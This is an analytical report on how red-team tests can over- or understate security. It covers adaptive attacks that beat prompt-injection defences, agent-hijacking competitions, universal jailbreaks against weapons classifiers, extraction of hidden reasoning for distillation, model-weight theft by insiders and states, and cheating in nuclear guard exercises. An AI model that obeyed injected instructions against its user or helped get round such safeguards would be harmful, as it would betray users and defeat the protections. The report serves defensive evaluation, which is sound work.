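*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used general methods that improve an attack over many rounds, and also invited people to compete at breaking the defences.

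The three defences in the table protect AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads so that the agent works against its user.

| Defence | How it should work | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
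| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure the judge hadn't scored it as a success by mistake. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

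These rates don't measure how much effort the attacks took, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all by an attacker with plenty of computing power. They chose whichever method seemed most promising against each defence, and when attacking the filters they could see the filter's confidence score. Against a defence called MELON, success rose from 76 to 95 percent when the attacking program had full details of how the defence worked. A real attacker may lack some of these advantages, but a developer who claims that a defence is robust can't assume so, and a near-zero success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence for the claim.

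On a selected set of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so comparing their best efforts with those of one program has the same problem as comparing 392 answers with one. The result still shows that a developer who tests only with software will miss attacks that people can find.

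### Competitions to hijack agents

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI companies.

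Every model failed at least once, but the large number of attempts makes this less informative. An even split would give each model about 19,000 attempts, and if these were independent, a model that failed on average only once in 5,000 attempts would have had about a 98 percent chance of failing at least once. The differences between models are more useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

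Even these differences need some care to interpret, since contestants choose how to spend their time. Beginners may make quick attempts on a model with a reputation for being easy to break, while experts spend days on a harder one.

After the competition, the analysts tested the attacks that had succeeded on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. Some families of attacks worked across many models and tasks, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

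A strong model will look good against a fixed list of attacks collected from weak models, because few of those attacks will work on it. A list of attacks that beat the strongest models is a harder test, but it will get easier as developers train their models on those attacks. CAISI argues that evaluations have to keep changing for this reason, and plans to use the competition data to improve its own.

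### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Some developers report how much work an attack takes instead of how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) does this for the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expects someone building such a weapon to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for most questions in a field.

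In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed three hours or more to get the eighth. In an earlier trial, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave nearly as much detail as an unprotected model.

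A universal test appears to be much stricter than an ordinary success rate. If Anthropic had asked only the first question, it would have counted 339 successful attackers instead of four.

The 50-hour average leaves out everyone who failed, as the average attack time in the APOD experiments did. If the other 335 people spent ten hours each, the whole group spent nearly 900 hours per universal jailbreak. To estimate how soon someone in a large crowd will find one, a developer needs that larger figure and the size of the crowd. For a skilled attacker working alone, 50 hours may be a better estimate, though four people are a very small sample.

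Anthropic's bug bounty then paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that the top prize works out to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, but that assumes the person succeeds. At the challenge's success rate of four in 339, the expected payment would be only about $300, and a skilled tester might prefer other work. Anthropic planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it paid.

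Anthropic also acknowledged that the challenge had tested earlier classifiers. The ones in its products were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests by mistake, so they might be easier to beat. Before release, Anthropic compared the old and new versions on fixed sets of attacks, and the new classifiers did better. They also blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 examples made with known jailbreaks. But the bounty programme and other red-teaming found several methods that extracted dangerous information, though in most cases the information was badly degraded.

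It is hard to judge from the challenge how much the jailbreaks degraded the model's answers. Anthropic scored the answers for specific details and says that unprotected models consistently did much better, with an average of about 7.0 points compared with 4.8 for successful jailbreaks. But the jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions, and contestants usually moved on as soon as they had enough points to pass, while a weapons builder would have reason to keep going.

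An estimate in expert hours also goes out of date when attackers get better tools, even if the classifiers stay the same. Anthropic's automated attack system, which outperformed the bounty hunters, is one such tool.

### Copying a model through its answers

Safeguards on a running model now also have to prevent distillation. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, a distiller has to collect many answers and pay to train another model on them, and gets only the abilities that carry over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a company distilling its own model can also use the model's internal activations, while outsiders usually rely on covert or indirect access.

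The defences differ too, because locked rooms and staff vetting don't stop a customer from collecting answers through the ordinary interface. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, says that the people behind the July campaign manipulated interactions with the company's models and didn't break its encryption or compromise a database. But each request gives the developer a chance to notice the campaign and stop it before the distiller has enough data.

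Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. These can contain information that the final answer leaves out, so OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning reduced maths performance from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but had no effect on writing code. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect some abilities much better than others.

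OpenAI compared two versions of the same student model, one trained on another model's exact reasoning and the other on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The student trained on the exact reasoning was usually better at cybersecurity tasks after initial training. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after further training, this student did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and did worse with less. Successfully protecting the reasoning would therefore make a model harder to copy in some cases, but people trying to copy it could still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

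### From 54 percent to 0.2 percent

In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of attempts to extract this hidden reasoning, including the reasoning for the current request. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses and also tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the attackers had no access to the model's internals and that the results combine attacks by six models.

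| Reasoning that attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The 54 percent figure is convincing evidence that the original safeguards were weak, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it. The drop is also too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. A developer can run tests like this before release, keep full records of every attempt, and repeat the tests whenever it changes something.

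The test can't show which change helped. OpenAI compared a newer model under new safeguards with an older model under old ones. The new safeguards combined additional training, classifiers and restrictions on reusing reasoning elsewhere. To separate the effects of these changes, OpenAI would have to introduce them one at a time.

Other attackers might also succeed more than 0.2 percent of the time. OpenAI trained the new model to refuse extraction attempts. If the training attacks resembled the test attacks, the model may have learned to stop those in particular, as happened with some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Human contestants in their study also found attacks that automated search missed, and OpenAI's headline result comes only from automated attackers.

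An average success rate can also hide one strong attacking model. If the six models made equal numbers of attempts, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded 1.2 percent of the time. A real attacker would soon switch to the sixth model. The sample size also limits how precisely the rate can be known. Two successes in 1,000 attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.02 and 0.7 percent.

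Even so, holding attackers to a 0.2 percent success rate protects better against distillation than against a request for a weapon design. One success in 1,000 attempts may be enough to get the design, but a distiller needs a large collection of reasoning. In a campaign of 16,000 requests, a 54 percent success rate would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, and a 0.2 percent rate only about 32. This advantage disappears if the distiller finds one method that works reliably and uses it for every request.

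Outside tests provide some check on a company's own tests. In July 2026, independent researchers found ways to extract hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses in its systems, Tom's Hardware reports. After the companies acknowledged the findings, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were fixed, but much weaker evidence that the models can resist attacks the researchers hadn't tried.

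*The Distillation Game* points to a similar problem in testing whether distillation works. Its experiments used defences that alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training. Student models that gave more weight to the most valuable examples recovered substantially more maths ability than ordinary tests had suggested. Developers testing such a defence therefore have to let both the student model and the person asking the questions adapt to it.

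In October 2026, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Unlike OpenAI's test, this result comes from actual use and covers real opponents, including any people among them. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers became better at hiding, the safeguards would look more effective than they are.

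### Finding and repairing flaws

Developers can reply that red-teaming helps them even without an accurate score, because a working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists and they can repair it. Chouldechova and colleagues largely agree, and criticize tests that people use to compare models or attacks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the two government bodies got requests past early versions of its classifiers by including false claims, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. They had unusual help, including unprotected versions of the models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The exercise was therefore a poor simulation of an ordinary criminal's attack,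 but this help let the testers find flaws much faster.

Anthropic also tested how well it could repair its classifiers. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, generated variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on them. On the newer prompts, the attack success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

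The repair raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on one set of difficult biology questions. The lower success rate shows that the repair covered more than the exact attacks used for training, but it was measured on attacks that people had written before the new classifier existed, so the attackers had no chance to respond to it.

The danger from a known jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak every 30 days and the developer takes three days to fix each one, a working jailbreak is available 10 percent of the time. Fixing each one in a day reduces that to about 3 percent. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

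That estimate doesn't cover attackers who keep a jailbreak to themselves. Anthropic thought a secret jailbreak was unlikely to give anyone lasting access, because bounty hunters or other testers would probably find the same flaw before long. How soon they find it depends on how similar their methods are to the attacker's.

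## Assumptions about the adversary

A red team stands in for an attacker, and its result applies to that attacker only as far as they are alike. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a company can't ask someone to hack it for 30 minutes and then consider itself safe from Russia for five years. That mismatch is extreme. Others are harder to spot, and some make the testers stronger than the attacker.

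### Staff, money and patience

Suppose a company hires four testers for 12 weeks, the minimum length of a European bank test. At five days a week, they work a total of 240 days. The table compares this with RAND's upper bounds for each attacker, taking "several months" as six months, "years" as three years, and a working year as 240 days.

| Attacker | People and time | Working days | The four testers' share |
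|---|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | 10 for six months | 1,200 | 20% |
| Routine state operation (OC4) | 100 for a year | 24,000 | 1% |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | 1,000 for three years | 720,000 | 0.03% |

When a red team puts in fewer working days than the attacker it imitates, the company looks safer than it is. At $1,000 a day per specialist, it would cost $1.2 million to match the working days of a crime syndicate and $24 million to match those of a routine state operation.

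It is harder to pay for a red team that is as patient as some real attackers. Bunn's *The Need for Creative and Effective Nuclear Security Vulnerability Assessment and Testing* (2020) describes thieves who studied the Antwerp Diamond Center for more than a year before robbing it in 2003. They found a way past every layer of its security. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in a supplier's software updates. Nevo says they then had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims. A 12-week test lasts less than a quarter as long as either operation, so it also makes the defence look stronger than it is.

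### Unpublished flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that nobody has yet reported publicly. States can collect them in ways that testers can't. Nevo cites Chinese rules that require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels other people use to report flaws. Nevo thinks three layers of defence work well against someone with one or two zero-days, but much less well against someone with 50 or 100.

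An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many zero-days it has. Suppose a company uses 200 software and hardware products, and there are 40 paths to its weights, each requiring an attacker to defeat three different products. An attacker with zero-days in only two products can't complete any path. One with zero-days in 50 randomly chosen products has about a 45 percent chance of completing at least one, and one with zero-days in 100 is almost certain to succeed.

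Nevo suggests giving testers imaginary zero-days, such as three cards that each let them pass one obstacle. This is a sensible substitute, but it can make testers stronger or weaker than a real attacker. Testers can play a card on whatever product is in their way, while a real attacker's three zero-days may all be in products the company doesn't use. Three cards may also be too few to represent a state that has 100 zero-days.

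The cards also can't represent a kind of attack that the testers have never heard of. Researchers first published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break encryption, in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known the method since the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency already knew it at that time. An attack like that could defeat several layers of defence at once.

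### Fear, crime and choice of target

Real attackers have more to lose than testers do. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*, a policy proposal about preventing tampering with AI models, that a state caught attacking US companies risks diplomatic damage and retaliation. It may also be unwilling to use a scarce zero-day on a less important target. A tester who is caught can usually resolve the situation by showing a letter from the client.

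Testers may try things that a spy would consider too risky, which makes the company look weaker than it is. But they may be easier to detect than a spy, which makes the company's alarms look better than they are. Nevo has heard companies say that their testers always get in but always get caught. He doubts that this proves much if the testers have no incentive to stay hidden, and thinks their pay should depend partly on success.

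Real attackers also break the law. Testers may follow an employee through a door or leave a doctored USB cable on a shelf, but they can't overpower a guard. Excluding an attack makes a company look safer, and Gekker and colleagues say that companies often restrict the permitted attacks further than the law does.

Suppliers pose a similar problem, because testers should not hack a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test. The company being tested can instead put harmless, marked code into an update it receives from a supplier and see whether anyone notices. This tests its defences against a compromised supplier, but not how likely a supplier is to be compromised. Assuming a compromised supplier may therefore make theft look easier than it is, although leaving suppliers out of the test makes it look too hard.

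An attacker can also choose the victim, whereas testers have to attack the company that hired them. The SolarWinds intruders planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations and then picked more than 200 for closer attention. Suppose a thief would accept a model from any of five developers, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being vulnerable. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is then 67 percent, which no single company's exercise would reveal. The thief's freedom to choose does help a well-defended developer, though, because the thief may go elsewhere.

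### When testers have the advantage

Giving testers documents and accounts saves them time, but it can also make a theft look easier than it would be, because a real intruder might never obtain them. Nevo argues that the company should choose these privileges in advance to match what a capable attacker could get. If the testers then succeed, the company can't dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker wouldn't have had them.

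Tests of a model's safeguards can favour the attacker even more. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends giving testers at least as much access to the model and information about its safeguards as a novice misuser would have. It also recommends giving them the same outside resources, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. The testers receive a score for each answer they submit and can look for the easiest harmful requests on the list. Someone building a weapon has no one to confirm that an answer is right and can't swap a difficult step for an easier one.

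Companies tend to object when testers seem too strong. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy began aggressive mock attacks on its nuclear sites. According to Bunn, the sites' operators complained that the attackers had unrealistic skill and knowledge, and the Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1981. Protests in Congress led to a similar programme the next year, and its tests repeatedly exposed serious weaknesses. Some of the complaints may have been fair, but the operators also had reason to complain because the tests were expensive and embarrassing.

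The testers' advantages usually don't make up for their disadvantages, because the two tend to apply to different parts of an attack. For example, having a network map doesn't help testers find out whether an engineer would take a bribe.

### How far commercial testers reach

Gekker and colleagues claim that commercial red-teaming that simulates crime syndicates (OC3) and some routine state operations (OC4) is generally available, although often expensive. They say that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states (OC5).

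A commercial red team can plausibly match the hacking ability of OC3, RAND's third class of attacker. A company can hire ten experienced professionals for six months, and they may well be better hackers than the criminals in this class. But OC3 also includes insiders with significant access, and a crime syndicate can threaten people. A commercial team therefore covers OC3 only if the test includes a realistic insider and some substitute for coercion.

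The word "some" is an important qualification in the claim about OC4. Private testers can learn the techniques a state is publicly known to use, but they don't have 100 colleagues, a stock of zero-days or a spy service. They could imitate an operation that relies on stolen passwords and known flaws much better than one that relies on recruiting an engineer inside the company. The claim about OC5 is the least likely of the three to be wrong, since hardly any company could assemble 1,000 specialists for years.

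Gekker and colleagues cite no studies or test results for this division. Three of them work for a red-teaming company, so they have relevant experience and a reason to think well of commercial services. They say there are no general standards for elite red-teaming against different levels of attacker. This applies to OC3 and OC4 as well as OC5, so a firm that advertises an "OC4 exercise" has no agreed definition to meet. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard describes defences against OC5 attackers, but that doesn't determine what a red team must be able to do to test those defences.

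We lack evidence that a red team's results predict anything. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to study whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies that do well in assessments have fewer security incidents.

### Why insiders are hard to simulate

Insiders deserve special attention because of their record in nuclear security. Bunn and Sagan write in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that in every theft of nuclear material where the circumstances are known, the thieves were insiders or had inside help. One database attributed 41 percent of insider thefts at other guarded sites to the guards.

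A large group of employees can pose a substantial risk even if each one is very trustworthy. Nevo imagines 50 employees who can all read the weights, each with a 98 percent chance of never stealing them. The chance that at least one steals them is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). If theft requires two willing employees, the chance that the group includes them falls to 26 percent. The 98 percent is only an illustration, but the example shows why it helps to reduce the number of people with access and require a second person's approval.

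That calculation assumes each employee decides independently, but coercion can break this assumption. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of the two managers who had to cooperate to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan also report that groups of insiders took part in about 10 percent of the crimes in one database, although none of the nuclear security experts in a survey considered such conspiracies highly credible.

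Nevo describes recruiters who appeal to an employee's beliefs, for example by claiming that a leak would make AI safer or more democratic. Recruiters may also ask for small favours first and then threaten to reveal them. A well-resourced attacker could train a promising candidate and have them apply for a job. A tester can pretend to be a recruiter and count how many employees report the approach, but can't threaten anyone's family or spend three years building a friendship. The test may therefore miss employees who would refuse a stranger but agree to help a friend.

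Besides the time that insiders have to study the defences, Bunn gives other reasons why they are difficult to assess:

- They can interfere with the evidence, for example by falsifying the records that would reveal a theft.
- Nobody knows how much knowledge to give an imaginary insider. One who knows everything is unrealistic, but someone with friends around the building may know far more than their job requires.
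- Much of the defence depends on colleagues noticing and reporting odd behaviour, which is hard to test without endangering the site.

He says organisations can test individual parts, such as whether someone can carry material out of a room without setting off an alarm. Testing how all the layers work together is extraordinarily difficult. For the rest, he recommends expert judgement and tabletop exercises in which staff plan how they would steal the material themselves.

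A company with model weights could do much the same. It could secretly ask a real engineer, with a promise of protection, to try to copy a decoy file. This would test the technical controls better than lending an outsider the engineer's password, because the engineer knows the system. It would not show how many engineers would actually try to steal the weights. And if colleagues notice nothing, that may be because a volunteer with a clear conscience doesn't show the warning signs. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had behaved in worrying ways that supervisors or colleagues noticed beforehand.

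### Who counted as an insider at Anthropic?

A test can include the right insiders only if everyone agrees who counts as an insider. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not require protection against insiders who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's models run partly in other companies' data centres, so critics asked whether this exemption covered those companies' staff.

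The critics understood "insider" to mean Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, data-centre managers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft were outsiders, and the standard required Anthropic to protect the weights from them as it did from other corporate spies. One critic thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access to a typical machine could extract the weights, in which case Anthropic was breaking its own policy. If the exemption for insiders also covered these managers, it might apply to 2,000 or 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 the critic had expected.

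An Anthropic employee replied that the exempt group was meant to be people authorised to access the weights, most of them inside the company. It was not meant to include data-centre staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and the employee believed the weights were well protected from them. But the employee had not personally checked every detail of the partners' controls and couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to systems instead of access to weights.

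Others defended the cloud companies. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers have a long history of defeating machines they can physically open. Nevo's comments partly support this. In 2024 he said that Nvidia's H100, then the only AI chip able to keep data encrypted during use, wasn't designed to resist physical attacks.

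The critics have the better case on the wording, since even the employee who defended the policy couldn't explain it. It is unclear who is right about the protection, but a test could help answer that. If a partner agreed, it could give a tester a technician's badge, tools and working hours at its data centre, and the tester could try to copy a decoy. The question still matters because Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections under its newer policy.

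### What a government team could add

Government agencies have some things that commercial testers lack, such as knowledge of unpublished vulnerabilities, experience recruiting people, and intelligence about who is attacking AI companies and how. Gekker and colleagues argue that government red teams could therefore assess security better than commercial ones, and perhaps do so almost continuously. They mention the US nuclear regulator as a model, since it stations at least two inspectors full-time at each reactor site.

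Banerjee and Aarne propose a more detailed plan. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to break into companies' training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private specialists would separately try to corrupt AI models, using copies of the training systems to avoid ruining a real training run. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The results would be classified, but companies would share anonymised lessons. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 US military exercise as the precedent.

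Their main concern is sabotage, but a team that can reach the training systems may also be able to reach the weights. They assign breaking in and corrupting the model to separate teams because few teams are good at both. But neither team then has to carry an attack through from the first break-in to a corrupted model, so weaknesses in between could escape notice.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving the specialists as much help as possible at first, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and taking some away in each round. An exercise that tests access to model weights could do the same. If a team succeeds with an administrator's account but fails with an ordinary employee's, the company learns roughly which attackers it can stop.

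A government team would still be weaker than a hostile state in some ways. Once an agency uses a zero-day in a test, the company will want to fix the flaw, and the agency loses a tool it may want for spying, so it may hold back its best zero-days. It also can't blackmail the company's staff. If the results are secret, the public has to trust the agency and the company when they say the test went well.

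### Attackers with AI

RAND describes each class of attacker by the people, time and money it has. AI weakens the link between these resources and what an attacker can do. At $1,000 a day, the $10,000 budget of a lone professional (OC2) buys ten days of a specialist's work. If software could do the same work for $20 a day, that budget would buy 500 days, over 40 percent of the crime syndicate's total in the table above. Software would help much less with bribing an engineer or getting past a guard.

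Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give many moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required a state's resources. Individual attacks might still be less sophisticated than a state's, but there could be many more of them. The UK AI Security Institute tracks this change by measuring the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and has found that the length is growing.

An attacker's chances can change very quickly as AI models become able to complete longer tasks. If a model completes half of the tasks that would take an expert four hours, and its risk of failing is the same in every hour of work, it would complete a 40-hour intrusion about 0.1 percent of the time. If the task length that models can handle at a 50 percent success rate doubles every six months, a model available a year later would complete half of 16-hour tasks and about 18 percent of 40-hour intrusions. With 100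 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would rise from 9 percent to near certainty. These figures are invented, and defenders would notice some of the failed attempts, but they show how an exercise that accurately imitated last year's criminals could badly underestimate the same people this year, even if their budget hadn't changed.

Testers need the AI tools that attackers have, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends for tests of safeguards. If the testers' model refuses to help with hacking while criminals use one with its safeguards removed, the company will look more secure than it is. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, so better models don't always favour the attacker. To find out which side has gained more, a company could repeat last year's exercise with the same scenario and number of testers, but with current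 tools on both sides.

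## Assumptions about the scenario and the rules of the test

Testers with the right skills and tools can still produce a misleading result if the rules make their attack easier or harder than a real one. Most rules have a sensible purpose, usually safety or cost, but a reader needs to know which side each rule helps to interpret the result. A rule that helps the defenders makes a loss by them more convincing than it would have been without the rule, and a win less convincing.

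The best-documented examples are the force-on-force exercises at US nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run them regularly since 1991 and publishes the outcomes.

### A mock attack on a reactor

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an exercise ran in 2025. Inspectors walk around the plant, study where the guards will stand and play out attacks on a model of the site. They then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries out these scenarios against the plant's guards, using electronic equipment in place of bullets and explosives. A separate set of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

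The attackers imitate the "design-basis threat", the NRC's description of the adversary that a plant must be able to defeat. Their goal is to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover spent fuel. Lochbaum (2014) explains that the rules also allow one plant worker to give them blueprints and let them in (*Nuclear inSecurity*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group). The test therefore leaves out conspiracies among several insiders.

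| Period | Tested | Defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants (47%) |
| 2013 | 65 exercises | 1 exercise (2%) |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 2 exercises (6%) |

The figures up to 1998 come from Lyman (2026), *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman, also at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is one of the NRC's sharpest critics, and he agrees that security has improved a lot since then. But the table compares failure rates per plant with failure rates per exercise, and each plant hosts more than one exercise. If the two failures in 2025 happened at different sites, 11 percent of the 18 sites failed. The sample is also small, and is compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent of exercises.

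Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants now fail each year. That is close to the 2025 result but too high for 2020 and 2024, when the NRC recorded no failures.

The NRC calls an exercise effective if the guards carry out their approved plan well. If the guards beat the attackers with tactics that the plan didn't anticipate, the NRC may call the result "indeterminate". So the exercises measure how well a particular plan works against a particular attacker, which is narrower than the chance that real terrorists would fail. The NRC classed eight exercises as ineffective between 2018 and 2025, but all of them led only to "Green" findings, its label for very low security significance, so the colours alone don't show that a plant's defence failed.

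### A month to get ready

Plant owners learn the date and time of the exercise more than a month ahead, according to Lochbaum. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the plant needs notice to keep people safe, schedule two sets of guards and find others to monitor the exercise. These are good reasons, but real attackers would give no notice.

Before 1998, plants strengthened their security ahead of the tests, and 47 percent of them still lost. The failure rate on an ordinary night would probably have been higher. The 30 effective exercises in 2025 are harder to interpret, because they show only that guards can usually win when they expect an attack.

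Increased alertness can change the result greatly if a thief has to get past several people. Suppose three employees could each stop a theft of model weights, and each catches the thief 80 percent of the time in the week of an announced test but 30 percent of the time in an ordinary week. If they act independently, the thief gets past all three 0.8 percent of the time in the test week and 34 percent of the time in an ordinary week.

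Knowing when the test starts and ends also helps the defenders. They don't have to stay alert through months without an attack, and they can postpone risky maintenance until the test is over. The testers can't delay their attack past the end date to wait for a better opportunity.

A nuclear plant can't easily stage a mock attack without warning its guards, who are armed and may shoot somebody if they mistake the exercise for a real attack. An AI company has much less justification for warning its defenders before a test of its network, and European banks already run such tests without telling theirs.

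### Who chooses the scenario

Suppose there are ten ways to attack a site and three of them would work. If the organisers pick scenarios at random, the chance that they miss all three depends on how many they run:

- With three scenarios, the chance is 29 percent.
- With two, it is 47 percent.
- With one, it is 70 percent.

A skilled inspector who looks for weak points will do better than this, while a company that picks scenarios it has already prepared for will do worse.

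The number of exercises per inspection at US plants has also fallen, from typically three in 2013 to two in 2025. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe only one exercise, which the plant will run. It wants to reduce the burden of regulation, and it says that involving the plants more will focus the exercises on finding their own deficiencies. Lyman replies that plants will be able to tilt the exercise in their favour. When the industry proposed something similar around 2000, David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

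The critics have the stronger case. A plant that chooses its own scenario has a reason to avoid the one it would lose, and an observer who sees a single exercise has little chance of noticing that it did. Plants can still test themselves as well, which is useful for finding problems.

Results also depend on who plays the attackers. Plants once assembled their mock attackers themselves, often including their own security officers, and the quality varied. In 2004 the NRC introduced a standard force trained to the NRC's requirements, which made results easier to compare. But the company that managed this force, Wackenhut, also guarded many of the plants. The NRC acknowledged that this could look like a conflict of interest, barred the attackers from exercises at their home sites and kept control of the scenarios.

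An exercise can't show how well a site would withstand attacks that its scenario leaves out. Lyman notes that the NRC has never required nuclear plants to defend against jets or drones, so a plant could win every exercise without anyone learning what a drone could do to it. Similarly, an exercise on stealing model weights won't show whether attackers could get them through a supplier or data centre that it excludes.

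### The guards who had seen the test

Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked the US Department of Energy's inspector general to investigate.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The two denied that this had affected what they did, but inspectors watched the simulations too and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The report concludes that the test results were tainted and unreliable.

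The guards might have won even without the leak, because the simulations may have been too pessimistic. The leak made it impossible to tell from this test. The site had wanted realistic data for its security plan, and live tests there cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s:

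- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target.
- A guard followed the attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
- Guards parked trucks where they would provide cover.
- Managers replaced weaker guards with stronger ones, or kept six or seven extra guards armed and ready.
- Guards took the batteries out of their laser equipment, or covered its sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that it wouldn't register hits.

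The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it. The last kind of cheating, removing a battery so that hits don't register, is possible only because the exercise simulates gunfire for safety.

A Wackenhut company guarded Y-12, and its staff helped plan the tests they would then take. The results could affect the company's fee. The inspectors recommended a stricter separation between the people who plan the tests and the people who take them.

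In August 2012, a month after intruders broke into Y-12, test material leaked again. The government had emailed a written test of the guards' knowledge to the site's main contractor, and it reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid" (Friedman, 2012, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*). According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, they told investigators they hadn't noticed its heading, which read "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

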